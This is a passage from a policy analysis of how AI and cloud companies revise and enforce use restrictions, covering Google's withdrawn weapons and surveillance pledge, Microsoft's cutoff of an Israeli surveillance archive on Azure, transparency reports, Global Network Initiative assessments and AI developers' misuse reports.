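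Google agreed to the classified work in late April. Its terms are known mainly from a report in The Information, which Reuters could not verify, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post. The agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Both parties state that the models are not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States and "should not be used for" it, and they take the same position on autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. But the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. A source separately confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

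Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, though unpublished clauses might undo that guarantee. In July, US senator Warren (2026) asked the Pentagon for the full terms of its classified agreements with Google and seven other companies, complaining that Congress had learned almost nothing beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. The Intercept had sued for the records but was still waiting for Google's classified agreement in September.

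The 2018 pledge might not have prevented this deal on weapons grounds, since injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model. The deal conflicts more clearly with the pledge on surveillance. The pledge's standard was international norms, while the contract's is reportedly what the law permits, and legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may lawfully buy commercial data about Americans and analyse it with AI. If the pledge had still been in place, Google would at least have had to explain how the two standards were compatible.

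Google still exercised some internal restraint after withdrawing the pledge. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Outsiders learned of this only through the press, and they can't tell what standard the reviewers applied.

The staff had much less influence this time. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal before Google signed it, and the total later reached about a thousand. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms. Turner, who had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with alternative contract language,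 learned of the signing from a Signal group and left in June. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relayed a BBC report of further resignations that October. Only the people who had demanded the 2018 pledge could enforce it, and by 2026 they could no longer make Google back down.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic revised their rules

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy as part of a general rewrite. It kept a narrower ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. It gave no public warning, and its changelog entry did not mention the deletion. Within days, a journalist at The Intercept compared the two versions and noticed the change. OpenAI gave its reasons, which may be good ones, only after that. It said that it wanted simple, universal rules and that some national security work, such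 as cybersecurity, fitted its mission.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from its own models. It dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and promised to publish regular risk reports instead. The policy is not a use restriction, but Anthropic can amend it in much the same way as one.

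| Revision | Public notice | Who approved it | Old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | None beforehand; vague changelog entry | Not disclosed | In outside web archives |
| Google, February 2025 | None beforehand; same-day post that left out the deletions | Not disclosed; two executives signed the post | 2018 post still online under an update notice |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Explained on the day it took effect | The policy's rules require board approval after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Earlier versions on Anthropic's website |

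Anthropic's process was the most open of the three, but the company still gave up its most demanding promise. Good procedure lets outsiders see what a company has abandoned and, if they have time, argue about it while they can still influence the outcome, but in this case they had no time.

### Should a developer be free to change its rules?

There is a decent case for letting developers revise their pledges freely. Google wrote its list in 2018, before chatbots were widely used, and could not have foreseen most of what it would be selling seven years later. A literal ban on weapons could stop a developer from helping to shoot down drones aimed at a city, and if nobody can correct the ban, people may die because of its wording. Developers who expect every promise to be permanent will also make fewer promises, or vaguer ones.

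On the other hand, a use restriction matters most when a customer offers a lot of money to have it lifted, and a rule the company can revoke at will is weakest then. Turner adds that when people who signed a pledge do nothing when their company breaks it, every later pledge they make is less credible. He concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

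The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A developer must be able to change a rule to correct it, but it rarely needs to do so overnight and without announcing it, while negotiating with the customer who wants the rule removed. Emergencies are the exception, and a developer could handle one by publishing a narrow waiver and keeping the rule. The Google case gives little support to the claim that revision needs to be quick. None of the reasons Hassabis and Manyika gave was urgent, and most had been true for at least a year.

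### Making revisions harder to hide

Dated archives are the easiest remedy. Reporters used an Internet Archive copy to show when Google's list disappeared. But outside archives have gaps and mistakes. AGORA's *Google AI Principles*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, dates the principles to 1 January 2018, five months before Google published them. A developer could solve this by keeping every version on its own site with the changes marked.

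Advance notice would do more, because it gives employees, customers and legislators a chance to object while the old rule still applies. If Google had promised twelve months' notice and announced the deletion when it did, the pledge would have covered the contract of July 2025 but lapsed about eleven weeks before the classified deal of April 2026. Google would, however, have spent that year defending the change in public. A company can also revoke a promise of notice, unless it puts the promise in its contracts or makes it legally difficult to amend.

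Published reasons help only if they address what the company removed. Google published several paragraphs of reasons but never mentioned the list it had removed. A better rule would require the developer to quote each deleted commitment, explain why it no longer holds, and name who approved the change.

An expiry date would tell outsiders how long they can rely on a rule. With a five-year term, Google's pledge would have come up for renewal in June 2023, when Nimbus was already running, and Google would have had to renew the ban, narrow it or drop it openly. But a customer could wait for the rule to expire. It would be safer for a rule to renew automatically unless the company publishes a decision to end it.

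Of these, advance notice combined with a reason for each deletion looks most useful, because archives only help after the fact and an expiry date can pass unnoticed. But all four measures apply only to published text. The public could not read the contracts that contained the reported Nimbus clause and Google's duty to adjust its safety filters for the Pentagon, and Google could have agreed to either without changing its published principles.

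## How Microsoft found and stopped a forbidden use of its cloud

Unlike Google's pledge, which limited what Google itself would build, Microsoft's ban on the mass surveillance of civilians also binds its customers, including governments, because it is part of the standard terms for its cloud services. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had looked into the Israeli defence ministry's use of its technology and found no breach. People with inside knowledge then went to journalists, and in September Microsoft enforced the ban by disabling some of the services it sold to the ministry.

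### The review that found nothing

In early 2025, press reports described how heavily the Israeli military had relied on Microsoft during the war in Gaza, and some employees protested. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm. eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* pointed out that Microsoft did not name the firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology, including its cloud platform Azure, to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the terms of service.

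Microsoft did admit that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies. But the forbidden data turned out to be on Azure, in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft ran those servers but had promised customers that it would not look at their content. It left this limit out of the May statement, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the ministry was at least not misusing Azure.

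### What the leak revealed

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's surveillance agency, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft files and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to the files, Azure servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of the data may have belonged to other units.

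According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure, the unit could store the calls of millions of people, usually for about a month, and go back to a person's calls if they later became of interest. Three intelligence sources said the archive had helped officers plan airstrikes, and several sources said it had prevented attacks on Israelis.

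Microsoft replied that it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored, and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft announced seven weeks later.

How much Microsoft's leaders knew is still in dispute. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in late 2021. Internal records of the meeting mention "sensitive workloads" but apparently not phone calls, and Microsoft says he attended for only ten minutes. People below him seem to have known more. The leaked files suggest that engineers expected the data to include audio, and an intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the Israeli subsidiary had received fairly clear hints.

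This helps explain why the May review missed the archive. The review had relied on assurances from staff in Israel, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Arab News, and executives in the United States came to doubt what those staff had told them. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that some employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the military. Several who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, says that the best-informed people disclosed the least.

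The reviewers also had a vaguer question to answer in May, because they were looking for harm anywhere in a ministry's use of many products, whereas the Guardian identified a unit, a location and a type of file. Still, Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) argued that years of published warnings about technology companies and the occupation gave Microsoft "ample reason" for closer checks.

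### Enforcing a ban without reading the data

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with a technical consultant working under the firm's direction. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in a memo, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), that nobody opened the ministry's content. The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including records of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

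Records like these can show that a customer rents an enormous amount of storage in a particular place, and emails may show what staff thought it was for, but neither can show whose voices are on the recordings. Microsoft depended on the reporters for that, and Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was within the terms.

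Microsoft has good reason to promise not to open customers' files, since few hospitals or banks would use a cloud company that searched their data whenever a newspaper made an allegation. But the promise also protects customers that break the rules. An AI developer that cannot read a customer's prompts has the same difficulty detecting misuse, and misuse of a model would probably leave less evidence. A detective using a model to track one woman's phone would not need the thousands of terabytes of storage or the daily contact with engineers that Unit 8200 needed from Microsoft.

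### What stopped and what continued

Microsoft disabled "specified" ministry subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services that one unit used. It has not published a list of the subscriptions, and neither Smith's memo nor the company's later summary names Unit 8200. Microsoft kept selling the ministry software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, including translation, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The ministry could therefore still buy the same general kinds of service, and outsiders can't tell what prevents another unit from ordering services similar to the disabled ones.

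The cutoff also came too late to affect the archive. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that the collection of calls held up to 8,000 terabytes and that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian's questions. If the plan went ahead, Microsoft ended only its own part in the surveillance. Amazon might also find it harder to cut off the unit's access, because the Project Nimbus contract reportedly forbids doing so.

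### Departures and final findings

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli sales subsidiary, was "stepping down", and praised the subsidiary's growth (The National, 2026). Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that he left after Microsoft's global management had investigated the subsidiary's work with the ministry. It also reported that several managers in the subsidiary's governance department had left and that Microsoft had put the Israeli office under the management of Microsoft France. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that the public shouldn't "have to infer the connection" between Haimovich's departure and the investigation.

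Microsoft had promised in August 2025 to publish the inquiry's factual findings. In June 2026 it released the five-page *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which it called a final update. The findings, which Microsoft said "remain the same", take up one paragraph and repeat what Smith had written in September. Microsoft did not explain who in the company had known about the archive, why the May review had failed or why managers had left. It also did not state outright that the ministry had broken the company's terms, although the Guardian reported that the initial findings showed this.

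The rest of the summary covers Microsoft's human rights programme and five changes to its procedures:

- stricter checks before it signs national security contracts;
- a review of how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of how its use policies apply when circumstances change;
- more guidance for employees on those policies;
- a channel through which employees can report misuse of technology, anonymously if they wish.

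The work on clearances may matter most, because an employee with a foreign clearance may be legally barred from telling headquarters what a customer is doing, and an anonymous reporting channel doesn't remove that restriction. Microsoft plans to describe its progress in its annual human rights report, but none of the five changes lets an outside body check the results.

Outsiders have had little success in getting more from Microsoft. In December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to assess how well its human rights checks worked, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). The following year, Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) said that a coalition of legal and human rights groups was still asking for the full findings and for an independent investigation of all of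 Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli government.

### The earlier review of AnyVision

Microsoft had used Covington in a similar dispute six years earlier. In June 2019, Microsoft joined a $74 million investment in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company that had to follow Microsoft's principles for the technology. Press reports then alleged that AnyVision's software powered a secret surveillance programme in the West Bank. In November 2019, Biometric Update's *Former U.S. Attorney General to audit AnyVision* reported that Microsoft had hired a Covington team led by Eric Holder, who had been attorney general under President Obama.

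M12, Microsoft's venture capital fund, published the result on its website in March 2020 in the *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision*. According to the statement, the available evidence showed that AnyVision's technology did not power the alleged mass surveillance programme and never had. Covington therefore "could not substantiate a breach" of the pledge AnyVision had made to its investor. This conclusion about one alleged programme doesn't establish how every AnyVision customer used the software.

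Microsoft sold its stake anyway. It said the audit had reinforced how hard it is to be a minority investor in a company that sells sensitive technology, because such an investor has little control over how the technology is used. It also stopped making minority investments in facial recognition companies. These decisions were sensible even though the audit had cleared AnyVision, because Microsoft would have been no better able to investigate the next allegation. But a company that controls a service may still not know how it is used. About two years later, Unit 8200 began storing calls on servers that Microsoft owned and operated.

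### Who controlled the reviews

Microsoft chose the outside reviewers in all three cases, and it controlled or shared control over what the public learned.

| | May 2025 review | Covington's Unit 8200 review | AnyVision audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Microsoft and an unnamed firm | Covington, with a technical consultant | Covington, led by Holder |
| Scope | Harm in Gaza and compliance with Microsoft's terms | The Guardian's allegations, without opening customer content | Compliance with the facial recognition pledge |
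| Result | No evidence of a breach | Evidence supporting parts of the allegations | Could not substantiate a breach |
| Published | Microsoft's statement | Smith's memo and Microsoft's summary | Summary in a joint statement with AnyVision |

Microsoft wrote that it chose Covington in 2025 for its experience with independent investigations and human rights. The firm found evidence that undercut what Microsoft had told the public three months before hiring it, so its work does not look like a whitewash. A law firm also has a reputation to protect, and employees may speak more freely to lawyers if they expect confidentiality.

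That confidentiality is less useful to outsiders. A law firm works for its client, and the client usually decides whether to release the firm's advice. A company can therefore learn a great deal from such a review while the public learns almost nothing, which seems to have happened with Unit 8200. Covington's review was also not an independent audit, because Microsoft supplied the records and limited the questions. The later discussion of pollution audits in Gujarat covers what happens when a company picks and pays its own auditor.

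Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the cutoff but asked Microsoft to investigate all its contracts and sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. Microsoft's published findings cover only the Guardian's allegations, so outsiders cannot use them to judge the contracts that continued.

### Enforcement that depended on a leak

The ban arguably worked. Microsoft had estimated internally that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, yet it cut off a powerful customer during a war. The Institute for Human Rights and Business thought this was perhaps the first time since the war began that a major US technology company had revoked the Israeli army's access to any product. Microsoft could instead have used its privacy promise as an excuse and said it had no way of knowing what was in the files. The written rule probably helped, because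 Microsoft could enforce its own terms without having to prove that the ministry had broken the law.

But Microsoft did not discover the breach, and its own review had cleared the customer. By September it was also under pressure from employees and investors, and storing data in Europe exposed it to European law. Under those pressures, even a company that cared little about surveillance might have given up the contract. The cutoff shows that Microsoft was willing to enforce the rule once the facts were public, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would have done if it had learned them privately.

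For anyone deciding how far to trust a similar ban elsewhere, Microsoft's failure to detect the breach matters more than its eventual response. The archive ran for about three years before the press exposed it, and its owners had time to move it, so the case would do little to deter another customer from doing the same.

Leaks provided evidence that no review by Microsoft could have obtained, since some of the sources were intelligence officers who had worked on the project. But a leak depends on someone taking a serious personal risk and finding reporters who can check the story. A dozen employees who openly opposed the contracts had lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025). Publishing a leak also warns the customer. And if nobody leaks anything, outsiders can't tell whether the customer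 is obeying the rule or its staff are keeping quiet.

A newer complaint relies partly on evidence that outsiders can collect. On 7 December 2026 the campaign groups Ekō and the Rights Forum asked the Dutch data protection authority to examine Microsoft's hosting of Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians use to apply for Israeli permits to travel, work or get medical treatment. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reported that the app collects fingerprints, photographs and locations. Whistleblowers had described where Microsoft stored the data, and Amnesty's technologists separately traced the app's requests to Microsoft servers in the Netherlands.

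The Israeli agency that runs the permit app Al Munasseq says that using it is voluntary, and Microsoft says it will answer regulators' questions. Whether the app counts as mass surveillance under Microsoft's terms is more debatable than it was for the phone calls. The Dutch authority would instead apply European data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Unlike Covington, the authority can also set the scope of its own investigation.

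## Transparency reports, from government data requests to AI misuse

The public learned about Unit 8200's archive because people inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence risked talking to reporters. Transparency reports are supposed to disclose this kind of information routinely. Internet companies have long used them to publish figures on government demands for user data, and AI developers now issue reports on how people misuse their models. The older reports give consistent counts, though US law makes some of the most important ones imprecise. The newer reports mostly describe individual cases, so outsiders can't use them to work out how often anyone breaks a use restriction.

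### Counting government requests

Governments regularly order internet companies to hand over information about users, such as the name behind an email account or the messages in it. A typical transparency report lists, for each country and half-year, how many requests the company received, how many accounts they covered, and how often the company handed over at least some data. Many companies also count subpoenas separately from search warrants, because a warrant needs a judge's approval. Readers can see from these figures whether one country's requests have doubled, or whether a company rejects far more requests from one government than another.

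Google published the first transparency report from a major internet company in 2010. The practice spread quickly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the agency's surveillance programmes. One programme, PRISM, collected data from large American internet companies. The companies wanted to show how few of their users the surveillance orders affected, but secrecy rules stopped them publishing the numbers. That July, technology companies, campaign groups and investors wrote to the US government to demand more openness about national security surveillance. The Global Network Initiative (2013), a membership body for companies and their critics, joined them. Facebook, Yahoo and Apple published their first reports on government requests later that year.

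In January 2014 the Justice Department agreed to let companies publish national security figures in broad ranges, and Congress wrote a version of this compromise into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. A company can choose between several formats. It may report twice a year in bands of 1,000, with separate figures for national security letters (FBI demands for basic customer records, which need no judge) and for orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It may use bands of 250 if it combines all these demands into one figure, or bands of 100 if it also reports only once a year. Companies that use the narrower bands therefore reveal less about the kinds of demands they received.

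Suppose an AI developer chooses the combined bands of 250. In the first half of the year it receives 12 demands, all letters asking for customer records. In the second half it receives 240, of which 200 are orders for the contents of conversations. The developer must publish "0–249" both times. Outsiders can't see that demands rose twentyfold, or that most of them now sought the contents of conversations. Ten more demands in the second half would have changed that figure to "250–499", which would look like a sudden jump. Because the lowest band starts at zero, readers also can't tell whether the developer received any demands.

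The law also makes a company wait 540 days before including the first order for a new kind of product. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact figures, including zeros, and lost in a federal appeals court in 2023.

### Government requests to AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on government requests for user data, but the format they inherited suits email better than their products. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes "reverse searches", in which police start with a prompt and ask the company who typed it. In one US case, investigators sought the identity of a ChatGPT user who had shared some of their prompts with an undercover officer. Abdalla considers that request appropriately narrow, since it helped solve a serious child safety case. But a request to identify everyone who asked a chatbot about a certain protest would also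 count as one request, and a table of requests would not show how many people's conversations the company had searched to answer it.

AI companies may also hold more revealing data. People tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine, and an AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and passwords. A government can obtain only the data that a company has kept and can link to a user. Deleting conversations quickly therefore protects users from surveillance by their own government, but destroys the evidence a developer would need to catch a customer using the model for surveillance. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models involved the same trade-off.

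These reports are voluntary in most places. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) proposed that Canada require AI companies to report every year on demands for user data from governments and police. That would be useful for users, but it would not help outsiders check a ban on surveillance. A developer's report includes a police warrant for someone's conversations, but it does not include the same police force's use of the model, as a customer, to analyse that person's phone records.

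### How the Global Network Initiative examines companies

Counts of requests also can't show whether a company handled them well. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) sends assessors into companies to try to find out. Twenty-two members founded it in 2008, and *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026) puts its membership at 125. The members are companies, campaign groups, academics and investors, and all four categories have seats on its board.

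Member companies of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) commit to its principles on freedom of expression and privacy, which draw on the UN Guiding Principles. Companies should obey local law, but if that law falls short of international human rights standards, they should look for ways to limit the harm, such as asking the government to put a demand in writing, interpreting it as narrowly as possible or challenging it in court. According to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, each company undergoes an independent assessment every two to three years. New members first assess themselves.

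The assessment has two parts. In the process review, the assessor examines the company's policies, staffing and systems for handling government demands. The assessor then studies a set of cases, typically eight, to see how the company applied those systems. The assessor reads internal documents and interviews staff for up to six months.

Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), the public report on the 2021/22 round, shows how much influence a company has over its own assessment. GNI's board accredits the assessors, but the company chooses among them and negotiates the cost and timetable. Six firms assessed the 11 companies in that round. GNI's other members may suggest cases to review, but the company and the assessor agree on the final list and must explain why they left out any suggested case. The company may draft parts of the assessment report, as long as the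 assessor verifies the facts, and may ask for corrections and the removal of confidential information.

GNI assessments also have some real protections. Assessors must disclose conflicts of interest, and for 12 months afterwards they can't take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it. They must also state whether they received enough information. Of the 88 cases in the 2021/22 round, 68 responded to suggestions from members other than companies, so the companies were not simply choosing the cases that made them look best.

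The full report goes to GNI's board and stays confidential unless the board agrees to publish it. In the 2021/22 round the board had 22 members, 10 of them from companies. The board votes confidentially on whether the company is trying in good faith to put the principles into practice and is improving. Aung (2025), in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, explains that in the current round a group drawn from GNI's wider membership makes a first determination, which the board reviews. If a company fails, the board can demand corrections, place it under special review or expel it.

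### What the verdicts tell outsiders

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all passed the first round of Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessments, according to Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. All 11 companies assessed in 2021/22 also passed, according to GNI's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). These results may well be right, since companies that don't care about human rights have little reason to join and let assessors in. But if every company passes, outsiders can't use the results to tell a careful company from a mediocre one. A company can also meet the standard by trying and improving, even if it still handles many demands badly.

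The Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment is not a judgement of how a company handled any individual case, and GNI does not present the cases in it as a representative sample. GNI acknowledges that it cannot determine whether a company acted properly on each of the thousands of requests the company receives every year. These limits are reasonable for an organisation that exists partly to help companies learn from one another, but they would make the assessment a poor test of a red line, where a single exception matters.

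The recommendations are often more informative than the verdicts. According to *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026), assessors or reviewers advised Zoom to create a dedicated human rights function under a senior manager, and the African telecoms company MTN to simplify its human rights playbook for regional staff. Both are sensible suggestions about procedure. Google, which also completed an assessment in 2025, had brought its human rights council into a wider compliance body. But in February of that year it had also dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, so a company can strengthen its human rights procedures while abandoning a specific promise.

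EFF had helped write GNI's founding principles, but it resigned over US government secrecy in October 2013, three months before the first verdicts came out. The NSA disclosures had shown that member companies might be under orders they could not mention to the other members, so EFF could no longer sign joint statements with them. EFF also doubted that audits of corporate practice, "no matter how independent", would uncover what governments did in secret. It acknowledged that many people in the industry disliked the interference and that GNI's companies had asked for permission to disclose more. A second member, New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights, resigned in 2016 (Labowitz and Posner, 2016, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*).

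EFF's argument still applies and is hard to answer. Making an assessor more independent will not help if the law forbids employees to tell the assessor about an order. Global Network Initiative's first public report, *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014), supports the general worry about access. It acknowledged that the companies had withheld some information from assessors, partly because of attorney-client privilege. An assessor examining an AI developer's classified contracts would probably face both problems.

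GNI defends confidentiality by arguing that it gives assessors and board members access that nobody else would have. A company is more likely to discuss a demand from an authoritarian government if its account won't appear in a newspaper, and publishing the details could show that government how the company resists. GNI therefore combines cases in its public reports and leaves out many names. In the 2021/22 round, assessors conducted 114 interviews and read thousands of pages of documents, far more than a journalist would normally see.

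This is a good defence of the assessment as a way to improve companies, but the assessment does less for the public, who have to trust that the board members from outside industry asked hard questions and voted honestly. It is still better than Microsoft's reviews of the Israeli contracts, because the full report goes to people who don't work for the company, including some of its critics. A developer could offer the same access to its exceptions and government contracts.

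The Global Network Initiative (GNI) doesn't do this for AI use restrictions today. Its principles mostly concern what a company does when a government makes demands of it, whereas the Israeli defence ministry was paying Microsoft for a service. Microsoft passed the 2021/22 assessment, which covered a period ending in October 2021, just before Unit 8200 began moving its archive to Azure. GNI plans to publish the results of Microsoft's 2026 assessment in 2027. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 15 companies that GNI scheduled for the current round.

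### What AI developers disclose about misuse

AI developers' misuse reports bear more directly on whether use restrictions hold. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including surveillance and conventional weapons. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and sellers of commercial spyware. Some were building systems to identify and monitor dissidents.

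The cases can be very detailed. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rewrite it until it went undetected. Anthropic also described how the group took over WhatsApp accounts and gained access to live camera feeds. These details are good evidence that Anthropic can investigate at least some of its traffic and is willing to ban people for what it finds. They also help other companies recognise the same attackers.

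But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and it states that they aren't typical. It also disrupted every operation it described, but it could only describe operations it had noticed. One attacker used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks, and readers can't tell whether that is unusually long. Anthropic found almost no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and pointed to their safeguards against cyberattacks. The safeguards may be the reason, but these models were also available for less of the period.

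OpenAI has published similar reports since 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered 10 cases of scams, covert influence operations, cyberattacks and similar abuse. In the October edition, OpenAI described banning a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers cases including romance scams and several covert influence operations. An accompanying post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Even a developer with perfect logs might therefore see only a harmless-looking part of it.

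Larger datasets have the same limits. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigators and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Outsiders know a good deal about those accounts but very little about the others that Anthropic banned. The company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, and 832 is equivalent to fewer than 6 in every 10,000 of those bans.

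The biggest omission is probably use by large customers with signed contracts, such as police forces and defence ministries. Companies write these reports about "threat actors", meaning criminals, foreign agents and others whom they are happy to expose. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and Yemen among the countries linked to the September cases. Large contract customers put more pressure on a developer's red lines than threat actors do. If the developer grants such a customer an exception, the use isn't a violation and the threat team has nothing to report. If the customer breaks the rule on a system the developer can't monitor, the team won't find out.

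### Why a rise in bans is hard to interpret

The number of accounts a developer bans depends on how many people break the rules, how many of them it catches and how many innocent users it bans by mistake. For a single rule:

bans = violators × detection rate + innocent users × false-positive rate

Suppose 1,000 accounts use a model for forbidden surveillance, and the developer catches 10 percent of them. It bans 100 accounts and misses 900. Six months later it reports 200 bans. Ignoring mistaken bans for the moment, at least three explanations fit:

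| What changed | Violators | Detection rate | Bans | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse doubled | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 1,800 |
| Detection doubled | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| Misuse halved and detection quadrupled | 500 | 40% | 200 | 300 |

The published figure is the same each time, although the number of violators who got away varies sixfold. Mistaken bans make the figure even harder to interpret. If the developer also has a million innocent users and wrongly bans 1 in 10,000 of them, it bans 100 innocent people, so half of a reported total of 200 could be mistakes. Anthropic has published how many banned users appealed and how many won, which gives some idea of the errors. But many people won't appeal if they can open a new account, and appeals can't reveal violators the company missed.

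Developers could estimate the missing figures. For years, Meta has reviewed random samples of what people see on Facebook and published estimates of how much of it breaks the rules. An AI developer could have reviewers or an automated system do the same with a random sample of conversations, though this would reduce users' privacy somewhat. It could also let outside testers open ordinary accounts and submit requests that break a particular rule. If the developer caught 20 of 100 test accounts, its detection rate for that kind of request would be around 20 percent, and 200 correct bans would suggest about 1,000 violators. If real violators hid better than the testers did, the true detection rate would be lower and the number of violators higher.

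Some developers already publish test results when they release a model, including how often it refuses harmful requests. These results are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often real customers get past the safeguards or how much of the traffic the developer can see.

### Fields that would test a red line

Misuse reports could provide a real test of a red line if developers used them to answer the same few routine questions, in the same way, every six months.

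| Field | What outsiders would learn | What developers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions granted, by rule and type of customer | Whether the developer has waived the restriction | Anthropic has described some exceptions and OpenAI acknowledges that it grants them; neither publishes a regular count |
| Requests for exceptions refused | Whether the developer gives up business to keep the rule | No regular count; individual refusals sometimes become public |
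| Share of traffic monitored | How much misuse the developer could possibly detect | No overall figure |
| Coverage by type of deployment | Where the developer cannot look | Anthropic's terms and data documentation give part of the answer, without traffic shares |
| Confirmed violations, by rule | Which rules people break | Anthropic publishes total bans; figures for a few categories; no breakdown for surveillance |
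| Detection and error rates in live use | How to interpret the number of bans | No regular figures by rule |

The number of exceptions matters most, because a developer can report excellent figures elsewhere while exempting the customer who most wants the forbidden use. The number of refusals would come closest to a costly signal, provided the developer counted only serious requests and disclosed their approximate value. Otherwise it could improve its record by rejecting hundreds of enquiries that were unlikely to become contracts.

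Monitoring figures need a breakdown by deployment. A developer might truthfully report that it monitors 95 percent of its traffic when the other 5 percent comes entirely from government systems, which could be almost all the traffic relevant to a ban on mass surveillance. The breakdown should separate the developer's own apps, direct business access, other companies' clouds and classified networks, where agencies may use special versions such as Anthropic's Claude Gov. California law requires disclosures from large developers, but these focus on catastrophic risks and would not provide this breakdown.

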